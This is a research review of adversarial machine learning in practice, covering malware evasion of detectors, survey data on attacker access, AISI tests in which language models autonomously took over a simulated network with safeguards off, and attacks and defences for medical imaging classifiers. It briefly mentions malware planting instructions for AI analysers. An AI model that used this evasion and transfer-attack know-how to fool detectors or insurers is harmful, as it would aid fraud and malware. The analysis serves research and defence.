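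This trade complicates the claim that real attackers have no use for adversarial machine learning. Someone who encrypts a file, checks it against antivirus engines and tries again after an alarm is carrying out a black-box attack by trial and error. If an engine uses machine learning and passes the file, the file is an adversarial example, even if nobody calculated a gradient. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking Gmail's classifier could also try random changes and keep the best ones. The evidence suggests that criminals search for changes that mislead detectors but rarely or never use gradients to find them.

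### How malware avoids detection in the wild

Recent measurements show that the simple disguises are common. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* cites a study by Di Pietro and colleagues of 2,667 malware families, in which the most common way to evade detection was process injection. Attackers use this technique to mislead dynamic detection by running malicious code inside another program that is already in memory.

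Packing is probably more common than older counts suggest. Packed data usually look random, so many tools test for randomness, and some malware authors add regular data to evade them. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) applied a new detector to 26,326 programs that earlier researchers had labelled as not packed, and found packed data in about 24.3% of them. The figure depends on the new detector's accuracy, but the 2025 team inspected samples by hand and concluded that the earlier tool had probably missed many packed programs.

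Attackers often do little to hide their code. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) examined 92 malicious packages, most of them presumably aimed at programmers who download ready-made Python code. Only 40 hid their code, all using standard text encodings that any programmer could reverse. One package used a simple trick to disguise which system functions it called. However, a detector had caught all of these packages, so the count may miss better-hidden ones.

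Attackers can also evade antivirus engines without finding a weakness in a statistical model, for example by hiding code that the engines already know. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) altered Android apps in six ways, including packing them and changing their digital signatures, and collected 971,000 reports from more than 70 engines. Detection fell, largely because the engines could no longer find code from blacklisted apps or because of how they checked signing certificates.

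Attackers adapt when defenders introduce a new kind of tool. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes techniques that malware authors are developing to obstruct automated analysis by AI. Some of these techniques plant instructions for language models.

### How many systems fit the researchers' assumptions

Even a willing attacker needs access to the model. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems about what an outsider could see or change (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, and another 34.6% described one that an outsider could attack only as a black box. 48.1% said outsiders could not query their model.

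Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries allowed in practice with the number that published black-box evasion attacks need.

| Queries open to an outsider | Systems in the survey | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

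The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most systems allow either very few queries or unlimited queries, while most of the research assumes something in between. About 24% of these systems allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000. Cutting the attack to 100 queries would be a large technical improvement but would raise the share only to about 29%. Grosse and colleagues therefore call for more research on transfer attacks, which need few queries or none.

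These figures may understate access to security products. About one in seven respondents worked in cybersecurity and a similar share in healthcare, so the percentages mostly describe other industries. Respondents also reported the access they intended to give. Cylance, for example, would probably not have said that outsiders could access its encrypted model.

Research and practice differ in more than their use of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20% included experiments on a deployed system, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. More than a quarter did not mention cost.

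### What happens when expertise gets cheaper

The economic argument depends on prices, and AI is changing them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI language models took over the network's research systems without human help in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

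The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each computer, but had no people or AI systems responding to alarms. Some of Windows' own protections were also off.

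AISI tested whether the models could gain control of a network and did not measure how often they could get a malicious file past a classifier, so any conclusion about malware detectors is an inference. The inference has some basis, because the models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which is also how an expert finds a detector's weak points. If this work costs a few hundred dollars instead of weeks of two specialists' time, many more criminals could afford tailored evasion. In the invented campaign above, cutting the price of the optimised perturbation from $10,000 to $500 would raise the profit from using it to $17,500, compared with $11,800 from the simple disguise.

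Some evidence also points against a sudden change. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on short tasks in three areas. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evasion, against 51% for the older model. Irregular does not specify what the evasion tasks were, so they may have little to do with static malware classifiers. Still, a model can evidently get much better at general hacking without improving similarly at evasion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the related point that the AISI test results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

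*AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (Mott, 2025) reports an older but more direct result. A specially trained language model wrote code that got past Microsoft's endpoint product about 8% of the time.

Criminals who use the public models also have to get past safeguards. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick its models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this protection doesn't extend to models that anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skill, down from six to ten. AISI warned that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps as quickly. If they do, safeguards on the Astra models will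 have delayed criminals by only months.

Cheaper expertise doesn't necessarily favour optimised perturbations, though. The same models can write new malware or a new crypter, which already worked without any study of the detector. In the inequality above, automation lowers C₂, but it may also lower C₁ and raise p₁. If simple disguises improve as fast as optimised ones get cheaper, most criminals will still have no reason to switch. Optimised perturbations would become more attractive if detectors got much better at stopping packed and newly written malware, because that would lower p₁.

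## Early attacks on diagnostic imaging models and the fraud argument

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) showed that attacks on diagnostic models work in the laboratory and argued that US health insurance gives people a motive to carry them out. There is less evidence for the motive than for the attacks, because people who defraud insurers with images have found easier methods.

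### Three diagnostic models under attack

The researchers built three classifiers modelled on prominent published systems. The first detected diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The second detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. All three started from ResNet-50, a network already trained on everyday photographs, which the researchers trained further on public medical images.

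Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps instead of one. It recalculates the gradient after each step because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes. If a step moves a pixel too far from its original value, PGD moves it back to a fixed limit. The researchers used 20 steps and a limit of 0.02, which is about five grey levels out of 256 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They could not see the difference between the original and altered images.

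They also tried a visible patch, optimising its pattern over all their training images, at varying positions and angles, so that the same patch would work on any image. For comparison, they made ordinary patches from unaltered images that the model associated most strongly with the wrong diagnosis.

| Images classified correctly | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
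| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box PGD attacks, the models' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. The black-box attacks were transferred from a substitute model with the same architecture as the target, so they still assume a well-informed attacker.

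The ordinary patches did more damage than the table shows. On chest X-rays they barely changed accuracy, but the AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, little better than guessing. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the test X-rays showed no pneumothorax. The optimised patches were far more effective, reducing the AUC to nearly zero. A clinician would notice any of these patches, so they matter only where software acts on an image before a clinician sees it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could attach one to a camera lens instead of altering the image file, but they tested patches only digitally.

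### From a diagnosis to a payment

A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, developed the argument about motive in the journal *Science*. It has four steps:

- An insurer pays for a procedure only if the patient's records support a diagnosis that justifies it.
- Insurers use software to check claims, and may come to require that a model confirm the diagnosis from an image.
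- The doctor or hospital that wants the payment also supplies the image, and can alter it first.
- As insurers learn to catch cruder tricks, fraudsters will turn to alterations that nobody can see.

Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of another patient's melanoma. The insurer could detect this by comparing new photographs with the patient's earlier ones, since skin photographs, retinas and X-rays can identify people almost as fingerprints do. An adversarial perturbation of the patient's own photograph would pass this check because the image still shows the right patient. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer might see nothing wrong with the model's answer.

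People other than dishonest doctors could also attack these models. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery, and a drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment in a clinical trial. A doctor might also trick an algorithm to get a patient a drug they really need.

The link between diagnosis and payment is well established. Finlayson and colleagues describe upcoding, in which providers bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, as rampant. They also give an example that involves no false statement. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse to pay, and to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Doctors who follow this advice choose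 an input to get a better output from the insurer's system.

There is much less evidence that insurers use a model to judge the image. In 2019, the machine learning that insurers used on claims mostly processed billing codes. Many insurers were beginning to ask for images as proof, but the melanoma classifier in the fraud argument was hypothetical. If a person checks the image instead, an invisible perturbation achieves nothing, because the reviewer sees the same mole. The dermatologist would also need the insurer's model or a good substitute, which control over the image does not provide.

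### Simpler fraud with real images

Criminals have used medical images to defraud insurers without using adversarial examples. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and False Statements* (2022), the Wisconsin dentist Scott Charmoli broke patients' teeth with his drill and sent insurers X-rays and photographs of the damage. The insurers assumed the images showed the teeth before treatment and paid for crowns. Charmoli billed more than $4.2 million for crowns between 2016 and 2019. ECRI's *Former Dentist Sentenced to 4.5 Years in Prison for Fraud* (2022) reports his sentence.

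Charmoli's images were genuine and showed the right patient, so a diagnostic model would have found real damage and no sign of tampering would have turned up in a check. However, prosecutors could show that he had performed far more crowns than most dentists in Wisconsin, which perturbing the images would not have hidden.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Thomas O'Lear, who ran a portable X-ray company in Ohio, billed for X-rays and visits that had not taken place as he described them, and when an insurer audited him, he passed off one image as several images of the same patient and even as images of different patients. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to repay almost $2 million (HHS OIG, *President Of Radiology Services Company Sentenced To 15 Years In Prison*, 2022). His case supports one step of the argument, since auditors can catch reused images.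 But his fraud did not depend on any particular diagnosis, so fooling a diagnostic model would not have helped him.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care, and no documented case appears to have emerged since. A successful attack might leave no visible trace, so one could have gone unnoticed. But a fraudster has little reason to study an insurer's model as long as a genuine X-ray with a false story is enough to deceive the insurer.

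Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects that the *Science* article treats doctors as the main suspects and largely neglects insurers. He points out that a doctor who alters an input to correct a model's mistake does much the same thing as one who alters it to cause a mistake, and that nobody can reliably tell the two apart when the true diagnosis is uncertain. He opposes the article's proposal to store a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera or scanner takes it, because he thinks this would also stop doctors from working around bad decisions.

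His point about ambiguity is a good one, particularly for billing codes, but he overstates what the fingerprint would prevent. It would reveal later changes to an image, but a doctor could still choose the camera angle, write the notes and appeal against a refusal. Few people would want doctors to correct a model's mistakes by secretly falsifying scans.

### Whether medical models are unusually fragile

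In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 models on the same three tasks with a much tighter limit of 1/255, or one grey level. PGD reduced accuracy to zero on retinal photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin photographs. They write that attacks on everyday photographs often need a limit above 8/255.

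The comparison with everyday photographs exaggerates the difference. The figure for photographs comes from attacks that force one particular wrong label, whereas Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong label. These goals are the same when there are only two possible diagnoses, but with the thousand categories of a standard photograph collection, forcing a chosen label is much harder than causing any error. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by shifting its pixels by about one grey level.

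Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the fragility. Medical images contain rich biological textures, which can draw a model's attention to large areas unrelated to the disease. More importantly, they argue, networks designed to sort photographs into many categories are too complex for a simple medical task. They plotted the model's error around individual images and found that it rose far more steeply for medical images than for photographs. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* cites other researchers who blame the standardised look of medical images, their similar backgrounds and a shortage of labelled examples.

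One experiment suggests that part of the fragility comes from information that is useful for diagnosis. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, altered each training image by at most four grey levels so that a network assigned it a randomly chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. A radiologist would have seen ordinary images with the wrong diagnoses. The only consistent link between image and label was the faint pattern the attack had added.

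The new network still did well on unaltered images with their correct labels. Its accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The faint patterns therefore help predict the right answer, so training a network for accuracy can lead it to use them. Everyday photographs contain such patterns too, so this helps explain why medical models are fragile but not why they would be more fragile than other models.

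Ma and colleagues also found that software could detect the attacked images, with an AUC above 98% for the best methods. Their attacks weren't designed to avoid detection, so the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector. False alarms would also be a problem if attacks were rare. If one scan in 100,000 were altered and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of normal scans, staff would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack.

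### Why chest X-ray results disagree

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, disputes the claim that PGD always succeeds against chest X-ray models. They reviewed 16 earlier studies and found that each used only one dataset and nine tested only one architecture. Nine also reduced the task to two labels, although one X-ray can show several diseases and radiologists often disagree about them. The experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues covered 18 diseases, three datasets and seven models.

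When the attack could change pixels by at most one grey level, a model trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) still ranked a correct disease first in 15.4% of cases on average, about ten times the rate for a model trained on another dataset, CheXpert. When the researchers compared the top three predictions with the correct diseases, a model trained on several datasets did best, at 35.6%. Which of two architectures was more robust also depended on the dataset.

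The result also depended on which wrong disease the attack targeted. When it targeted diseases that rarely occur together with the patient's own, the top-three score of the model trained on several datasets fell from 32.1% to 11.1%. A general success rate can therefore obscure the results of the attacks most likely to lead to the wrong treatment.

These results show that attacks don't always achieve "100% success", but they don't show that the models are safe. At a score of 15.4%, a model still fails in most cases, and the average appears to include weaker attacks transferred from other models. Some of the apparent robustness may also come from attacks failing to find the most damaging changes. In one test, the top-one score rose from 3.8% to 8.1% when the attacker could make larger changes, whereas a perfect attack would have done at least as well as before. Ghamizi and colleagues acknowledge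 that 25 steps may have been too few.

In recent studies, medical imaging models have been vulnerable to varying degrees. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reviews research in which susceptibility differs between architectures and partly persists after adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tests a network that stands in for a human reader when engineers choose CT settings. Image changes too small to see, made in a single gradient step, fooled the network up to about 75% of the time.

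### Why a scanner artefact is not an attack

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, conclude that models may fail in routine use, even without an attacker. They trained a network on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. On 150 test images, a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They argue that differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and poor transmission cause changes of similar size.

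This reasoning covers the size of a change but not its direction. Gabriel and Yusuf used images of 224 × 224 pixels. Under the square-root rule that Fawzi and colleagues proved, random changes to such images would shift the score of a linear model with equal-sized weights only 1/224 as far as a worst-case change of the same size. Random noise would then need an amplitude 4.7 times the full range from black to white to match the 2.1% attack. Finlayson and colleagues had already written that adversarial noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance".

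Scanner artefacts can be systematic, though. A calibration error may brighten the whole image, and blur changes neighbouring pixels together. If 60% of the equal-sized weights were positive and 40% negative, brightening every pixel would shift the score a fifth as far as the worst-case attack and about 45 times as far as random noise. An artefact could therefore cause errors, but researchers have to test it to find out. Gabriel and Yusuf tested neither random noise nor real artefacts of the same size.

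Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measure this kind of risk directly. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any permitted change δ causes an error. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model stays correct when δ comes from a specified range of ordinary changes:

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) = y),

where y is the correct label. If one ordinary change in a million causes an error, a model fails the adversarial test for that image but has a probabilistic robustness of 99.9999%.

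They tested two networks on slides of bowel tissue. ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Ordinary change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Poor focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brighter | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Darker | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Ordinary changes can therefore do serious damage, as Gabriel and Yusuf fear, but the damage depends on the type of change. One of their results also suggests that blur is harmful. When they smoothed the attacked X-rays as a possible defence, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 34.7%, about the same as guessing among three diagnoses. They did not report the effect of smoothing unaltered X-rays, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the blur itself.

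Training against worst-case changes can also help with ordinary ones. Mouton and colleagues compared normally trained and adversarially trained networks on images with artificial noise, blur, compression and similar faults.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, with faults | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
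| Retinal scans, with faults | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Under a strong attack, the ordinary networks classified at most 0.04% of images correctly, while the adversarially trained ones classified between 57% and 74% correctly, depending on the dataset. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in 229 models trained on non-medical images. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random changes, while methods designed only for random changes preserved more accuracy on clean images but gave less protection against attacks.

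A hospital with consistently good images could lose more from adversarial training than it gains, since accuracy on clean images fell by more than ten percentage points in both of these tasks. A clinic with old or varied scanners might benefit from it. Mouton and colleagues used images of only 32 × 32 pixels. They also did not try training on the ordinary faults themselves, which might achieve much of the same benefit with less loss of accuracy on clean images.

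## Attacking imaging models without full access

An attacker who breaks into a hospital network may be able to alter scans but unable to see the diagnostic model's parameters or send it test images. They then have to compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers. Finlayson and colleagues' transferred attacks did well, but their substitutes closely resembled the targets. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, measured how much that resemblance matters.

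### How closely a substitute has to match

The researchers studied three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in 88,702 retinal photographs, 14 conditions in 112,120 chest X-rays, and breast cancer that had spread in 327,680 image patches from lymph node slides. For each task, they trained networks of two designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some networks started from random weights. Others were pretrained, meaning they started with weights from training on the everyday photographs in ImageNet, a public collection, to classify them.

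The attacks changed each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 grey levels. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit by looking at the images, and the change was already faintly visible on chest X-rays. They averaged the results of a one-step attack and PGD. As a control, they shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. At this strength, the shuffled perturbations had almost no effect.

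The first table gives the AUC when the target and substitute models were trained on the same images. An AUC of 0 means the model scored every diseased image below every healthy one.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target with random start | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
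| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Pretrained target, random substitute, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

On retinal photographs, the attack was very effective when the substitute and the target were both pretrained, even if their architectures differed, but it had little effect when only the target was pretrained. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target was pretrained could try to fool a pretrained substitute and one trained from scratch at the same time, as the attackers of Magika did with substitutes of different architectures, but Bortsova and colleagues did not test this.

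Next they trained the substitute on different images. All these models were randomly initialized. Without an attack, the targets scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87.

| Substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Equal number of other images, same design | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Half as many other images, same design | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
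| Equal number of other images, different design | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Half as many other images, different design | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The other images came from the same collection, so an attacker using another hospital's scans would probably do even worse. In the last row, the attack lowered the retinal AUC by only 0.06. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier studies of transfer attacks on medical models all trained the attacker's model and the target on the same images, so their success rates apply better to a product trained on public data than to one trained on a hospital's private archive.

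These results also qualify Ma and colleagues' finding, from white-box tests, that medical models are unusually easy to attack. In the transfer tests, perturbations became visible before they were highly effective.

### Why the same starting weights create the same weaknesses

The linear model from the first section shows what a transfer attack needs. If all the weights have the same size, an attack computed on a substitute pushes each pixel the right way only where the two models' weights have the same sign. If they agree on a share a of the pixels, the target's score moves by

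(2a − 1) × the white-box shift.

In that example, the white-box shift was 2 and the patient's score was 1, which corresponds to a 73% probability of disease. Agreement on 75% of the pixels gives a shift of 1, just enough to lower the probability to 50%. Agreement on 55% gives a shift of only 0.2, which lowers the probability to 69%, and agreement on 50% gives no shift.

Pretraining probably increases this agreement in two ways. Two pretrained networks of the same design start from identical weights, and their weights may stay similar because they need less further training. Pretrained networks may also keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs, such as how to detect edges and textures. Identical starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because attacks also transferred well between pretrained networks of different designs, which cannot share weights.

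The second explanation also fits the differences between tasks. Pretraining improved accuracy most on retinal photographs, where it also increased transfer most. On lymph node slides, it did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less well between pretrained models than between models that started from random weights. However, three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and pretraining made the slide models slightly more vulnerable when the target had only a tenth as many training images.

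### What it costs to build an unusual model

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of at-risk systems consider using private training data, custom network designs and random starting weights, if accuracy doesn't suffer much. They also advise developers not to publish details of the design and training data, but to be open about how they evaluated the system.

Skipping pretraining can make a model perform much worse. With about 3,900 retinal images, a pretrained model had an AUC of 0.88, while a randomly initialized model had only 0.61. A transfer attack cut the pretrained model's AUC to 0.13 when the substitute model had the same design and to 0.45 when it had a different one. The attack barely affected the randomly initialized model, which still scored 0.60, but a model that poor would be of no use to a clinic.

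The recommended secrecy would also hide the mix of patients and scanners in the training data, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether a product suits its own patients. It protects only against attackers who cannot get the model. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, point out that an attacker may be able to buy the product and extract the model, as happened with Cylance. Private training data seems the better choice of the two, since it makes transfer harder without hiding anything about how well the product works.

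### Why a success rate is not enough

Two attacks can fool a model equally often even though a radiologist would notice one of them at a glance. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore measured three other quantities for each attack:

- L2 distance, the Euclidean length of the perturbation.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels; higher values mean less distortion.
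- Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern; identical images score 1.

One study tested seven attacks on seven networks, using four medical image collections and five perturbation limits from 2 to 32 grey levels. Across all 3,500 combinations, attack success had almost no correlation with three measures of how much the image changed: −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2 distance. In transfer attacks on convolutional networks, an older type of image model, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the limit grew sixteenfold. Attacks between vision transformers, a newer type, succeeded more than 91% of the time.

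The recommendation to report several measures is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Curl and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical tasks. They also counted an attack as successful whenever the model misclassified the altered image, even if it had misclassified the original too. A model that guesses at random among the seven diagnoses in their skin collection is wrong 86% of the time without any attack. Success rates that start this high have little room to rise, which would explain why larger perturbations hardly mattered. They mattered much more in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments with properly trained models, where raising the one-step attack's limit from 0.5% to 2.5% of the brightness range lowered the retinal AUC from 0.56 to 0.32.

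The result for attacks that combined several substitutes, 92.3% compared with about 81% for the others, has a similar problem because the combination apparently included every network of the same type, and therefore the target itself. PSNR and L2 distance also give the same information when all images are the same size, so their perfect rank correlation follows from how they are defined. A more informative report would give the model's accuracy before the attack, the effect of shuffled perturbations, and the success rate at a level of change that clinicians don't notice.

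### Whether a realistic scan can still fool a model

None of these measures was designed for medical images. Radiomics is the practice of computing standard measurements from a scan, such as the coarseness of its texture. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Fréchet radiomic distance (FRD)*, use such measurements to compare two sets of images. A Fréchet distance compares both the averages and the spread of the measurements. For a single measurement with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, its usual form is

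d² = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

The distance is therefore small only if the two sets have similar typical textures and vary to a similar degree.

Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, searched for perturbations that fool a model while keeping this distance small. They adjusted wave-like patterns across the image instead of single pixels. They used particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidates at once and moves them towards the best found so far, without using the model's gradient. When they required a distance of at most 0.05, successful attacks became rare on several medical models. They conclude that radiomic realism intrinsically limits what an attacker can do.

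That conclusion is too strong. A search without gradients can easily miss perturbations that a gradient-based search would find, especially in an image with tens of thousands of pixels, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. The measure also favours the defender. An earlier version of the FRD paper, *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), lists sensitivity to adversarial attacks among the metric's advantages, so a strict limit on the distance excludes many known attacks from the start.

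*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* seems to show the opposite. The attack uses Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that works by removing noise. It compresses an X-ray, adds noise, and has the generator remove the noise, guided by a short text prompt containing an invented word. The generator and the diagnostic model stay fixed while the attack adjusts only the numbers that represent the prompt, until the rebuilt X-ray is misdiagnosed.

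Against models that detected many diseases at once, the attack reduced the AUC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. Its images had an average SSIM of 0.91, compared with 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for the one-step attack. But PGD left visible patterns and the one-step attack left conspicuous noise, so it was easy to produce more realistic images than theirs.

A clinician gave the altered image the same reading as the original in 95.9% of cases when the task was to find a single condition, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but in only 73.8% when it was to look for many diseases. Some of the differences in the other 26.2% may come from the ordinary inconsistency of human readings. In other cases the attack may have changed what the X-ray showed, and a model that changes its answer then hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

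*CoRPA* (2025) changes clinical findings in a radiology report and uses a generator to produce a matching X-ray. This is a useful way to imitate missed or mistaken findings, but here too the new image may show a different disease from the original.

The two results from 2026 do not contradict each other, because their tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* |
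|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses the model's gradient | No | Yes |
| Search covers | Wave patterns in the image | The representation of a text prompt |
| Realism measure | FRD of at most 0.05 | SSIM, LPIPS and FID, plus a clinician's reading |
| Outcome | Successful attacks rare | Large drop in AUC |

LPIPS and FID compare images using neural networks trained on everyday photographs. FID and FRD are both Fréchet distances, but they are built from different measurements, so the diffusion attack's average FID of 51.23 can't be compared with the FRD limit of 0.05. The diffusion images might well exceed that limit, since compressing and rebuilding an X-ray probably changes its fine texture even without an attack. Researchers could check by computing the FRD of those images, and could test the supposed limit by repeating Mahmoud and colleagues' search with gradients.

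Even if the limit held, it would protect a hospital only if software enforced it. Radiologists don't compute radiomic distances when they read a scan, so an attacker who wants to avoid human suspicion can accept a much larger distance. An automatic check would also have to work on individual scans, but the distance describes sets of images, and a single odd scan barely changes the average of a large set.

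The diffusion attack is also less practical than a transfer attack because it needs the target model's gradients. Its developers leave transfer to other models for future work.

### Defences against attackers who know about them

Cleaning up the images with smoothing or JPEG compression did little against the diffusion attack. On the multi-disease model that the attack damaged most, each method raised the AUC by about 0.02 or less. Adversarial training raised it from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 on unaltered images.

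Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, try to detect attacked images instead. Their detector adds weak random noise to an image and checks how far the model's answer moves. The noise should hardly affect the answer for an ordinary scan, but it should break up an adversarial perturbation, so that the answer swings back towards the truth. The detector raises an alarm when the answer moves by more than

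θ = 2 × the standard deviation of the movement on clean images.

On chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, the detection method caught an average of 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. A hospital that processes 1,000 scans a day would have to investigate about 30 false alarms daily. The method is easy to add to an existing system because it needs no extra training and little computation.

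Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the detector, because noise destroys the information that an attack depends on. They tested only four standard attacks, none of which took the detector into account. The attacks also stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which leaves an image barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where a little noise may push it back. A real attacker could continue for a few more steps.

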